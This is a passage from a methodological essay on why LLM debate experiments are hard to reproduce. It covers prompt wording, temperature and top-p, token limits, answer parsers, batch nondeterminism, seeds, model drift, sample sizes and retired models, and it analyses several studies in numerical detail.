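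The variant with the skilled debater shows why a record needs to include both which model the opponent was and how the prompt described it. If the record names only the model, this variant looks like an ordinary self-debate, and readers can't see why confidence rose less. Instructions about the debater's own reasoning can have a similar effect. When the prompt asked debaters to also consider why the opponent could win, confidence rose by only 3.1 points.

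### A change in the system message

Li and colleagues used a simpler test, a single challenge rather than a full debate, to measure how readily a model changes its answer. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, then receives an argument for another option and a request for a revised answer. There are eight of these probes per question because the argument comes in four strengths, each with and without a claim that other experts have chosen the same option.

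They repeated the probes under three system messages. The default gives the model the role of an expert. The second is an instruction to consider only the quality of the logic and treat group agreement as irrelevant. The third is an instruction to pay close attention to consensus, on the grounds that group wisdom is often reliable. In tests with 200 questions and three copies of Mistral Small 4, the model changed its answer in 6.6% of probes under the logic message, 42.1% under the default, and 64.5% under the consensus message.

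The consensus message must have made the model more willing to give way even to a lone challenger. The overall rate at which the model gave way rose by 57.9 points, but only half of the probes mention other experts. Even if the rate on those probes had risen from zero to 100%, the overall rate would have risen by only 50 points. The rate on the other probes, which involve a lone challenger, must therefore have risen by at least 16 points.

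All 22 models that Li and colleagues tested changed their answers more often under the message about consensus than under the one about logic. The difference was largest for Mistral Small 4, while for Qwen3-32B the rate rose only from 67.5% to 70.0%. A record that included the user's messages but left out the system message would therefore lose little for Qwen3-32B but be useless for Mistral Small 4. The paper has a small gap here, because it describes the system messages for the models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but Mistral Small 4 ran through OpenRouter.

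### How an instruction to agree changed a ranking

An earlier result shows that wording can decide which debate method looks best. Smit and colleagues tested a method called Multi-Persona, in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disputes it, and a judge model decides. It did worst of the seven methods on MedQA. Its best configuration reached 58%, while Medprompt, which involves no debate, reached 65%. The final answers were on average worse than the angel's first answers, apparently because the devil had to disagree even when the angel was right.

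The researchers then added an instruction to the devil's system prompt: "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". They tried values of X from 0 to 100 on 376 of the exam questions. The best value raised Multi-Persona's accuracy by about 15 points and that of another debate method, Society of Minds, by about 5, but hardly changed ChatEval's. With X set to 90, Multi-Persona went from last place to first on the full set. The researchers had chosen that value using questions from the same set, which favours Multi-Persona slightly but is unlikely to explain such a large reversal by itself.

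More agreement was not always better. On 50 arithmetic problems designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong, accuracy was higher when the devil disagreed strongly. A devil that agrees 90% of the time is also far from what the method's inventors intended, so readers can no longer tell from the name "Multi-Persona" alone what the debaters were doing.

These experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now far behind current ones. A later benchmark, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), reports that collaborative debate consistently outperformed adversarial debate. This fits the pattern on the medical questions, but it does not isolate the effect of the agreement instruction, because the benchmark compares whole methods that differ in several ways.

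### When models get different wording

Giving different models different prompts creates a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result equally well. This can happen unintentionally. Li and colleagues had one program for models behind an API and another for models on their own machines. Half of the probes include a claim that other experts agree with the challenge. In the API version, "2 out of 3 other experts in this discussion" have chosen the option, while in the local version "most other experts" have "already converged" on it. The researchers regard the two as equivalent in meaning, but the first implies that one expert still disagrees, and the second suggests that the discussion is nearly over. The arguments also differ, and the local version of the strongest one includes the statement that the model's reasoning contains a fundamental error.

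The system message had a larger average effect on the API models than on the local ones (0.88 against 0.61 standard deviations). Comparisons between the two groups are uncertain because the difference could come from the models or from the wording.

The same confound could affect one of the paper's main results, that model families that change their answers more often in the probes also collapse more often in debates. The rank correlation across seven families is 0.89. Most local models had high scores on both measures, and most API models had low ones. If the local wording was more persuasive, it would have raised the probe scores of the same models that were collapsing for other reasons, which would have strengthened the correlation. The wording can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 31B also ran locally and had a low probe score and no collapses. Running one open-weight model with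 both wordings would show how large the effect is.

### Identical or tuned prompts

The obvious remedy is to give every model the same prompts. This is fair when comparing how models behave under the same conditions, such as which becomes most overconfident after the same instructions, because differences in the results can't come from differences in the prompts. Identical prompts also protect against uneven effort, since researchers who tune prompts for each model may spend much more time on the prompts for their own model than on those for its rivals.

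But identical wording isn't necessarily neutral. Researchers usually develop a prompt by trying it on some model, and it may suit that model best. Smit and colleagues found that the agreement setting they had chosen with GPT-3.5 also worked well for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B. Comparing the three models with that setting would put Mixtral at a disadvantage, even though each received the same instruction. When the question is what each model can achieve, tuning the prompt for each one is fairer. This applies especially to research on oversight, where the theory assumes that both debaters make the strongest arguments available to them. If a dishonest debater loses because its prompt was clumsy, the result is weak evidence that honest debaters have an advantage.

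Suppose two models each answer the same questions with two wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% right | 62% right |
| Model B | 60% right | 68% right |

With wording 1, model A leads by ten points. With wording 2, model B leads by six. If each model gets the wording that suits it, A leads by two. All three comparisons are correct, but they measure different things, and a study that tries only one wording can't show that the ranking depends on the wording. Where researchers have the resources, running every model with every wording is therefore better than choosing between the two approaches.

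Another drawback of tuning is that prompts and settings that work well on some questions may fail on others. Smit and colleagues checked this by choosing each method's configuration on two datasets and testing it on a third of the same kind. On medical questions, every method except Multi-Persona beat a single model answering alone. On the other questions, the single model beat every method except Multi-Persona and a simple majority vote. A tuned comparison is fair only if each model gets the same number of tuning attempts, on questions that the researchers don't use for the final test. The record should also include the wordings they rejected, since a prompt chosen over fifty others has been tuned more than one chosen over two.

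## Settings that change the course of a debate

Each request to a model includes settings as well as a prompt, and the researcher's script adds rules, such as how many versions of a speech to generate, when to end the debate, and how to extract the answer from a debater's text. Papers often mention these settings and rules only briefly. But in DebateLedger, one model's collapse rate (the share of initially correct majorities that ended up wrong) fell from 48% to 3% when Li and colleagues reran the model with different settings.

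### Temperature and top-p

Before each word, a model computes a score for every candidate. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature. A small T stretches the differences between the scores, and a large T shrinks them. Suppose a debater is about to name the main danger of private space flight and has three candidates:

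| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| debris | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| accidents | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| monopoly | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a debater that picks "monopoly" instead of another word can end up making a different argument, which its opponent then has to answer. At temperature 0, the sampling formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely word instead. Repeated outputs are then very similar, though not always identical.

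Top-p removes unlikely words altogether. The software keeps the smallest group of the most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to total 100%. With p = 0.75 and T = 1, it keeps "debris" and "accidents", whose probabilities become 67% and 33%.

Programs differ in whether they apply temperature or top-p first. With T = 0.5 and p = 0.75, a program that starts with temperature gives "debris" a probability of 78%, which exceeds p, so it always picks that word. A program that starts with top-p keeps two words and then picks "debris" 80% of the time. A record that lists both settings but not the program is therefore incomplete.

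In DebateLedger, the three copies of a model ran at different temperatures (0.5, 0.7 and 1.0). This is harmless with copies of the same model, as long as readers know about it. But Li and colleagues also tried a few panels with three different models, in which each model kept the same seat and therefore the same temperature. If one model changed its answer more often than the others, its temperature could be the reason.

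Researchers can lose track of a temperature that their script doesn't save. The first version of Li and colleagues' appendix listed a temperature of 0 for the single-challenge probes, but the models had given their initial answers at the debate temperatures. Only the replies to the challenges used 0, where the provider supported it. The saved probes for several later models have no temperature field. Li and colleagues corrected the description but say they still don't know how much the reply temperature affects the results.

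### Unsupported settings and changing defaults

Reasoning models often allow less control over sampling settings. When OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, its API rejected requests that set temperature or top-p. Anthropic didn't allow a changed temperature while Claude's extended thinking was on. DeepSeek's API accepted both settings for its reasoning model R1 but ignored them, so that existing scripts would keep working. OpenRouter also normally drops settings that a model doesn't support. A script can therefore record a temperature of 0.7 that had no effect on the debate, so the saved copy of the provider's documentation should cover settings as well as model names.

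Some debate papers leave every setting at its default, but defaults can differ between models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, and write that "models were used with default configurations". OpenAI's o3 always reasoned before it answered, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only on request. Anthropic's API also has no default maximum output length and requires one in each request, so either the researchers or their software library chose it.

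The default settings could also have affected which questions the models debated. To find out what a model believed, Carro and colleagues gave it each scenario five times and took the most common response, then checked the result with reworded versions. They dropped every scenario on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145 of 300. Repeated answers tend to agree more at a lower temperature, so the same procedure with other settings might have kept different scenarios.

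Changing only the model name in a script can also change the default settings. OpenAI's default reasoning effort was medium for GPT-5 but none for GPT-5.1, released three months later. Reporting a "default configuration" therefore identifies a model's settings only if readers can find out what the defaults were on the day of the run.

In Li and colleagues' debates, DeepSeek V4 Flash had reasoning on because that was the provider's default. The first submitted version of their paper didn't mention this. They could correct the omission because their call logs recorded reasoning tokens for 2,985 of the 3,000 responses in these debates.

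### Output limits and reasoning effort

Khan and colleagues asked their debaters for arguments of about 100 words. Their script then rejected any argument with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words, and if too few candidates passed, it shortened one and marked the cut. They introduced these limits because their model judge preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker. When they ran a small tournament with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, the debaters' ratings rose with length. Without a limit, a debater could rank higher partly because it writes more.

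The maximum output length in an API request is a limit on tokens. When the model reaches it, the text stops, even in the middle of a sentence. In most APIs, the limit includes the reasoning, so a model can reach it before starting on the answer.

The same token limit affects some models much more than others. In one set of probes, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 12.8% to 15.8% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the file, but under 0.3% of those from Qwen3-4B. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached a limit of 8,192 tokens before it finished reasoning in 13% of its responses. Li and colleagues excluded the affected debates and doubled the limit for the next experiment.

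Effort levels change how much a model reasons. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b debated the same kind of exam questions at two levels:

| | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Final accuracy | 73.3% | 77.0% |
| Collapses | 43 of 1,384 | 33 of 1,491 |
| Corrections | 78 of 488 | 49 of 402 |

Debate added about four percentage points at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at medium. More reasoning left fewer errors for the other copies to correct, so a paper that reports the benefit of debate without the effort level omits part of the explanation. Higher effort can also produce more responses in which the parser finds no answer. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of such responses was 0% at low effort, 2.5% at medium and 7.6% at high.

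### How a parser finds the answer

Li and colleagues require debaters to end each response with "Final Answer" and a letter. The parser searches for this phrase first, then for looser wording such as "the answer is C", and then for a letter alone in the last lines. If it finds none of these, it takes the last letter anywhere in the text that matches an option.

This last rule is sensible for a finished response in the wrong format, but it can give the wrong vote for a response that was cut off. If the text breaks off after "Option C looks tempting, but it ignores", the parser records a vote for C, although the model was about to reject it.

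When the parser finds no letter in a reply, the script leaves that copy out of the vote if the experiment is a debate, and counts the reply as unchanged if it is a probe. DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to change its answer least often of 22 models, in 4% of probes under the default system message, but the parser could not read 62% of its replies. Among the readable replies, the rate would be about 10%, close to that of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

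To see how much such rules matter, Li and colleagues audited 1,620 debates from their public data. Each debate has an initial and a final majority, and the alphabetical tie rule decided 321 of these 3,240 majorities (9.9%). At least one tie occurred in 290 debates. They then removed the last-letter rule and classified the debates again as preserved, collapse, correction or unrepaired. Without that rule, the parser could find both majorities in only 957 debates, and 55 of these (5.7%) changed category.

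The 5.7% probably understates the parser's influence because it leaves out the 663 debates that the stricter parser couldn't classify. Those debates are the most likely to have depended on the last-letter rule.

The tie rule alone can change whether a debate method appears to help. The three panels of different models each answered 200 questions. With alphabetical tie-breaking, corrections exceeded collapses by 14, 6 and 0. When Li and colleagues counted ties as undecided and wrong, the same answers gave differences of 22, 8 and 7. The third panel therefore went from no benefit to a gain of 3.5 percentage points.

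### The rerun of four Qwen models

Most debates the stricter parser couldn't classify came from Qwen models with long responses. Four of these models debated about 200 questions each with reasoning on, and had by far the highest collapse rates in the study. Li and colleagues then reran these four with reasoning off.

| Model | Collapses, reasoning on | Collapses, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 of 78 (41.0%) | 10 of 154 (6.5%) |
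| Qwen3.5-9B | 39 of 82 (47.6%) | 4 of 158 (2.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 127 (22.0%) | 4 of 166 (2.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30 of 101 (29.7%) | 4 of 164 (2.4%) |

The second number in each cell is the number of questions the initial majority got right. For the two smaller models, it roughly doubled when reasoning was off. Reasoning usually helps with exam questions, so the doubling suggests that something went wrong in the first run.

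Most responses in that run stopped before stating a final answer, so the parser used its fallback. Their lengths fit the script's default limit of 1,024 tokens, but Li and colleagues didn't keep the call logs, so they can't confirm that this was the limit. If the parser picks letters out of unfinished reasoning, the majority can be right by luck in one round and wrong in the next, and the data will show a collapse even if the copies never changed their answers.

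Either reasoning or truncation could explain why the models in the table collapsed, because switching reasoning off also made the responses short enough to finish. Separating the two would take a third run of the same models, with reasoning on and a much higher length limit.

The closest evidence comes from four older models, Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, which reasoned with a limit of 16,384 tokens and collapsed in only 1.2% to 3.3% of cases. Those models answered different questions, and ties counted as wrong, but counting ties that way would tend to raise the collapse rate. I expect truncation to explain most of the difference for the newer models too, but without the third run this is a guess.

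Many APIs and inference engines return a stop reason, which shows whether a response finished or reached the token limit. If the script had saved it, readers could count the truncated responses and check whether collapses were concentrated among them, but they couldn't recover the answers the models would have given without the limit.

None of the four models took part in DebateLedger's main 6,925 debates, so those counts are unaffected. But they did contribute to two other results, with very different consequences.

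Across seven model families, the rank correlation between how often models gave way in probes and how often they collapsed was 0.893 with the original data and 0.929 with the rerun. It stayed high even though Qwen's average collapse rate fell from 25.1% to about 4.1%, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the families and ignores the size of the differences. Qwen fell from first to third in collapses and from second to fourth in giving way in probes, so the two orders still matched well. The correlation across the 14 individual models was less stable, falling from 0.860 to 0.623.

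The second result concerned a stopping rule: if the majority changes in the first round of discussion, ignore the rest of the debate and return the initial majority. The rule prevents some collapses but loses some corrections.

| | Original data | With the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Debates | 1,255 | 1,256 |
| Collapses | 129 | 22 |
| Corrections | 97 | 23 |
| Collapses prevented by the rule | 74 | 16 |
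| Corrections lost | 56 | 17 |
| Net benefit | +18 | −1 |

The benefit disappeared. Even the original +18 was uncertain, since the confidence interval for the change in accuracy included zero. All 129 collapses in the original data came from the four Qwen models. On the other models in that group, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections. A team that adopted the rule because of the first result would probably have been compensating for the effects of a token limit.

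### Best-of-N

A debate transcript normally shows one speech per turn, but the script may have generated many and kept the most persuasive, a method called best-of-N selection. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debater writes N candidate speeches, a program checks their quotations, and a preference model then reads each candidate without access to the story. Because the opponent is writing at the same time, the script uses a stock reply in place of the opponent's speech: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

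The preference model must choose answer A or B, and a candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the debater's side. In one example, two candidates score −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.3%. The script puts the first into the debate and discards the second.

With this method and a related one, in which a critic suggests improvements, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four models. Seven of them were GPT-4-Turbo and another seven were Claude 2.1. They compared debaters by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude 2.1 without selection defines zero, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 reached 79. The predicted win rate of the second against the first is

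1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61

so the same model should beat itself 61% of the time if it can choose from four speeches. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 reached 141, only 62 points higher. Selection can thus matter as much as a change of model, although it has limits: GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16 stayed at −60, below Claude 2.1 with no selection at all.

Part of the gain from choosing among several candidate speeches may come from temperature. Khan and colleagues used 0.4 for a single speech, 0.8 for two to 16 candidates, and 1.0 for more, because choosing among candidates is pointless if they are all alike. They found no further gain for GPT-4-Turbo beyond 16 candidates and suspect the higher temperature was the reason. A label such as "best-of-32" therefore reflects a change in temperature as well as in the number of candidates.

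The gains were largest when the preference model was the same model as the judge, so the selected speeches were to some extent tailored to that judge. More persuasive speeches made the judge more accurate under the debate protocol but less accurate under consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions.

A run record should therefore include the number of candidate speeches compared (N), the temperature, and the preference model with its prompt. Storing the rejected candidates and their scores would also let others work out which speech a smaller N would have selected, though not how the opponent would have replied to it. This can mean storing a lot of text, since Khan and colleagues' script requested three candidates for each one it needed, or 48 for a single best-of-16 speech, to get enough of the right length.

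### Rounds and tools

More rounds give debaters more chances both to correct errors and to introduce them. When Khan and colleagues extended their debates to as many as six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 Turbo became clearly less accurate as a judge after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds. The measured advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends partly on how many rounds the researchers run.

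The stopping point also matters in debates without a judge. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Mistral Small 4 had lost 4 of 140 correct majorities after Round 3 and 7 after Round 4. Some of their stored debates have no fourth round, so they use Round 3 as the endpoint for their main comparisons, which they can do only because they kept the answers from every round.

Tools add another source of text to the debate. Khan and colleagues' quotation checker converts the quotation and the story to lower case, removes punctuation, looks for an exact match, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers instruct the judge in the prompt to trust only verified quotations. Judges did best with quotations alone. When the researchers removed quotations from the debate and left only arguments, judges became less accurate, since a debater defending the wrong answer could invent evidence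 more easily.

A later researcher who has the code and the story can repeat this check exactly. This is much harder with a tool such as web search, which may return different pages the next day. The record of a debate that uses such a tool therefore has to include the search terms and the text that each debater received.

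## Why repeated debates differ under the same settings

Two runs of the same debate can produce different transcripts even when researchers record and reuse every model version, prompt and setting. At temperatures above 0 this is partly intentional, because the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. But the text often varies at temperature 0 too, where the software always picks the most likely word, and it can vary even when researchers run the models on their own machines.

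### Rounding and batch size

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round as they add, and the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 and 4, it gets 1004 and rounds this to 1000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds this to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which eight numbers, added in 10,000 random orders, produce 102 different totals.

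The calculations that produce a model's text normally don't add up parallel results in whatever order they finish, and multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on the same graphics processor gives exactly the same result. Thinking Machines Lab therefore disagrees with the common assumption that the order of addition varies because graphics processors do thousands of calculations in parallel and add up the results as they come in.

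A server processes requests together in batches, and the size of these batches varies. In a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of the additions for the same request. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a researcher can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all endpoints return varying results.

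Outsiders can't check this inside a commercial service, but Suzuki tested it on a private server. Eight simultaneous senders together submitted each of 70 prompts five times to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. With ordinary software, the output varied on 58 prompts and the model's judgment varied on 5. With batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, all 350 outputs matched the outputs from a run that handled one request at a time.

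A tiny rounding difference usually has no effect on the text, but it can change the next word when two words are almost tied. If "debris" leads "accidents" by 0.0001 and a different batch shifts the scores by 0.0002 in favor of "accidents", the software picks "accidents" even at temperature 0. The model then continues from a different sentence, and the two versions differ more and more. Reasoning models are especially prone to this, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. In the paper's tests, changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changed the responses.

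### What a seed fixes

The software computes the random numbers used in sampling from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In the temperature example, the debater at temperature 1 chooses "debris" with a probability of 60%, "accidents" with 30% and "monopoly" with 10%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "debris" if it is below 0.6, "accidents" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "monopoly" if it is higher. If the seed produces 0.95 for this choice, the debater warns of monopoly every time that seed is used.

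A fixed seed reproduces the same output only if the probabilities stay the same, and the seed doesn't affect them. Suppose the draw is 0.59995, and rounding in a different batch lowers the probability of "debris" from 60% to 59.99%. The same seed now selects "accidents". Changing the model, prompt or processor can also change the output, even with the same seed.

On a shared server, the random numbers themselves can depend on the batch if the requests in it take turns drawing from one sequence. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, avoids this by letting each request have its own seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the method. The software adds a random amount to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total:

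zᵢ / T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the candidate's score, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. Over many seeds, each word comes up exactly as often as under ordinary sampling. If the order of additions is fixed as well, the same input and seed always give the same text, even at a high temperature.

Suzuki notes that commercial providers describe their seeds only as "best effort". Suzuki requested seed 0 and temperature 0 wherever the API accepted them, but eight of the fourteen combinations of model and route rejected temperature 0, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. All fourteen gave different outputs to the same prompt at least once, and in twelve the judgment changed at least once.

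If three copies of a model start with the same prompt, temperature and seed on a deterministic engine, they will write the same answer and have nothing to debate. Each copy needs its own seed, and the run record has to list all of them. Repeating a debate with the same seeds on such an engine also produces the same debate every time, so researchers have to change the seeds between repeats to find out how often the Proposition wins a motion.

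### What determinism costs

LMSYS tested SGLang with the model Qwen3-8B in 50 trials. In normal mode, one prompt run in batches of different sizes produced three or four different outputs. In a harder test with prompts cut from the same long text, a single prompt produced up to 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, each prompt produced the same output every time.

The price is speed, because the deterministic software can't always use the fastest way of dividing up the work.

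| Test | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 61.5% |
| LMSYS, average of six tests | 34.35% |
| Suzuki, Gemma 4 31B | 18% |

The Thinking Machines Lab figure corresponds to a task that took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's community forum. The three tests used different workloads, so they don't prove that the slowdown is shrinking. At these rates, debates that normally take ten hours would take about 12 to 16, which most research groups could accept.

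Availability is a bigger obstacle, because researchers can switch on deterministic mode only for models they run themselves, and not for all of those. When LMSYS published its results, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suzuki could not run Qwen3.8-27B in batch-invariant mode.

Even when a deterministic system works, it guarantees repeatable results only within one configuration. When Suzuki moved the system to another type of graphics processor, 30 of 650 judgments changed although the prompts were identical. Two machines with the new processor gave exactly the same results, so the system was as repeatable there as on the original processor.

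The engine's limit on how many prompt tokens are processed in one step also mattered. After Suzuki lowered it from 16,600 to 4,096 and sent eight requests at a time, two runs differed on 143 of 776 outputs, even in batch-invariant mode. Debates may be particularly prone to this problem because their prompts get longer with every round.

### How a difference spreads through a debate

A changed answer in an ordinary test affects only one question, but a changed speech in a debate can affect later speeches because the script copies it into their prompts. Suppose that in a rerun of the debate on governments' role in space, the Proposition opens by warning of monopoly instead of debris. The Opposition's opening can still be the same, because both debaters write their openings at the same time. But in the rebuttal, the Opposition has to quote the claim it attacks, which is now about monopoly. In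 their final speeches, the debaters then weigh a disagreement that wasn't in the original debate.

If each of the six speeches has a 90% chance of matching the original word for word when its prompt is unchanged, the chance that the whole debate matches is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Multiplying the probabilities is valid even though a change in one speech can cause changes in later ones, because the whole debate matches only if no speech differs, and every prompt stays the same until one does.

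Li and colleagues' debates, with three copies and four rounds of answers, contain twelve responses, so an exact match is less likely still:

| Chance that one response matches | All 6 match | All 12 match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.02% |

Repeated runs can produce different text but the same verdict. Suzuki tested Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API, using single answers rather than debates. Across five runs within one day, the output text varied on all 70 prompts, the passages the model cited as evidence varied on 23, and its judgment varied on 11. The other 59 judgments stayed the same in all five runs, which a comparison of the text alone would have missed.

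Close debates are the most likely to change winners if they are repeated. When Prasad and Nguyen's panel splits three to three, the judges' confidence scores break the tie, so a change of a few points in one judge's score can reverse the result. The judges are also language models, so their judgments may vary even for the same transcript.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared debate with private revision, in which each copy of the model sees only its own previous answer. In an early test with Qwen3-8B, they generated new initial answers for each condition. The initial majorities differed on 38 of 200 questions (19%) before any discussion began. They could directly compare the conditions only on the other 162, where each condition was right on three questions that the other got wrong.

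The larger follow-up started debate and private revision from the same saved answers, which removed the variation in the first round. In debates with opposing sides, a script can do the same by replaying stored openings and generating only the later speeches. The follow-up also repeated the later rounds, six times with debate and four times with private revision for each of the twelve combinations of model and question set. This reduced the chance that a difference between the conditions came from one lucky run.

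### Telling drift from run-to-run variation

In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out that studies with language models are hard to reproduce both because output varies between runs and because a model can change while its name stays the same. They cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and provided material for a rerun. The reviewers could run only five of these 18 studies, and none fully reproduced the original results.

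To separate drift from run-to-run variation, researchers need to repeat runs within each period as well as compare periods. The repeats show how much results vary when nothing has changed. If the model has drifted, results from different periods should differ by more than that. Suzuki found this pattern in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two outputs for the same prompt differed 1% to 9% of the time when they came from the same day, and 18% to 52% of the time when they came from different days. For the other models, judgments varied no more between the two days than within one. Two days are too few to tell a lasting change from a temporary server condition, so each period should include several days.

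Li and colleagues checked for drift by sending the same 20 exam questions to one Gemini Flash-Lite model three times a day on 27, 28 and 30 April 2026. They followed each answer with their eight challenges, making 540 requests a day at a cost of about 35 cents. For each question, the initial answer was the same in every repeat and on every day, and so was the share of challenges that led the model to change its answer.

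They treat this as evidence of stability for one snapshot of one commercial model, and warn that it sets no limit on what a future update could change. The panel also tested single answers and short exchanges, not whole debates, and recorded only the chosen letters, which can stay the same even if the model's explanation changes every time.

Twenty questions also leave room for a fair amount of change. If none of n independent questions changes, the highest rate of change that is still compatible with the result, at the 95% level, is

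1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 questions, this is 14%, so the model could have changed its answer on one question in ten without the panel showing it. The same formula applies to repeats of a single prompt. As Suzuki notes, five identical runs rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

### How many debates a comparison needs

Win rates take much more data than fixed test questions, because the outcome of each debate is partly chance. Suppose a model won 50% of its debates in March, and researchers want to know whether it wins 60% in September. The number of debates they need in each period is approximately

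n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). With 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more careful version gives 388, so the researchers should plan for about 390 independent debates in each period.

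Smaller changes in win rate take many more debates to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%, about 90 debates are needed in each period, and for a rise from 50% to 55%, about 1,560. With 60 debates in each period, as many as Prasad and Nguyen ran between different models, the win rate would have to rise from 50% to about 74% for the same chance of detection. Their 60 debates were spread over ten models, so each model took part in far fewer.

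On a deterministic system, a single changed output proves that something about the system is different. The researchers still need the 390 debates to find out whether the model now wins more often.

### Several debates on one motion

Most researchers have fewer than 390 motions, so they run many debates on each. Debates on the same motion are not independent, because one side may be easier to argue and the debaters tend to bring up the same points each time. If the Proposition wins 60 out of 65 debates on one motion, researchers may learn little more than that the motion favours that side.

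The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much debates on the same motion resemble each other, from 0 (no more than debates on different motions) to 1 (always the same result). With m debates on each motion,

effective number of debates = total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a modest ρ of 0.1 makes a large difference:

| Motions | Debates on each | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 1 | 390 | 390 |
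| 39 | 10 | 390 | 205 |
| 6 | 65 | 390 | 53 |

In a statistical model of which debates collapse, Li and colleagues estimated the correlation within questions at 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.56, and the correlation within models at only 0.04. These values are on a different scale from win rates, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that the question can matter far more than the model.

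Using the same motions in both periods helps, since a motion that favours the Proposition does so in both March and September. The researchers can calculate the change in win rate for each motion and average the results. To estimate the uncertainty, they draw motions at random with replacement, keep all the debates on each motion they draw, and recalculate the average change. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated averages form a confidence interval. Drawing individual debates instead would treat the 65 debates on one motion as independent, and would usually make the interval too narrow.

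Whether intervals are computed by drawing individual debates or whole questions makes little difference when there are many questions with few debates on each. Li and colleagues found that the first round of discussion improved the prediction of a collapse by 0.099, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The interval was 0.080 to 0.118 when they drew individual debates and 0.081 to 0.119 when they drew whole questions.

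With only six motions, as in Prasad and Nguyen's study, even drawing whole motions is unreliable, so an exact test is safer. If nothing has changed between the periods, swapping the March and September results for any motion should make no difference on average, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose which motions to swap. Even if the win rate rose on all six motions, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2 in 64, or about 3%. If it fell on one of them, the result might not be significant at the 5% level, however many debates the researchers ran on each motion.

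## What remains when a model is withdrawn or replaced

Comparing a model's behavior in March and September is possible only if the model is still available in September. Prasad and Nguyen finished their debates in May 2025. Eighteen months later, most of the closed models they used (those whose parameters the developer keeps secret) are no longer available through their developers' APIs.

### Ten debaters, eighteen months on

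| Model | Situation in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| claude-3.7-sonnet | Retired 19 February 2026 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | Retired 19 February 2026 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | Shut down 1 June 2026 |
| o3-mini | Shutdown set for 23 October 2026, no longer among upcoming shutdowns |
| gpt-4o-mini | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| qwen-max | Closed model, and the name does not identify a snapshot |
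| deepseek-chat | Weights of both possible versions are public, but nobody can tell which one debated |
| qwq-32b, gemma-3-27b-it, deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-14b | Weights are public |

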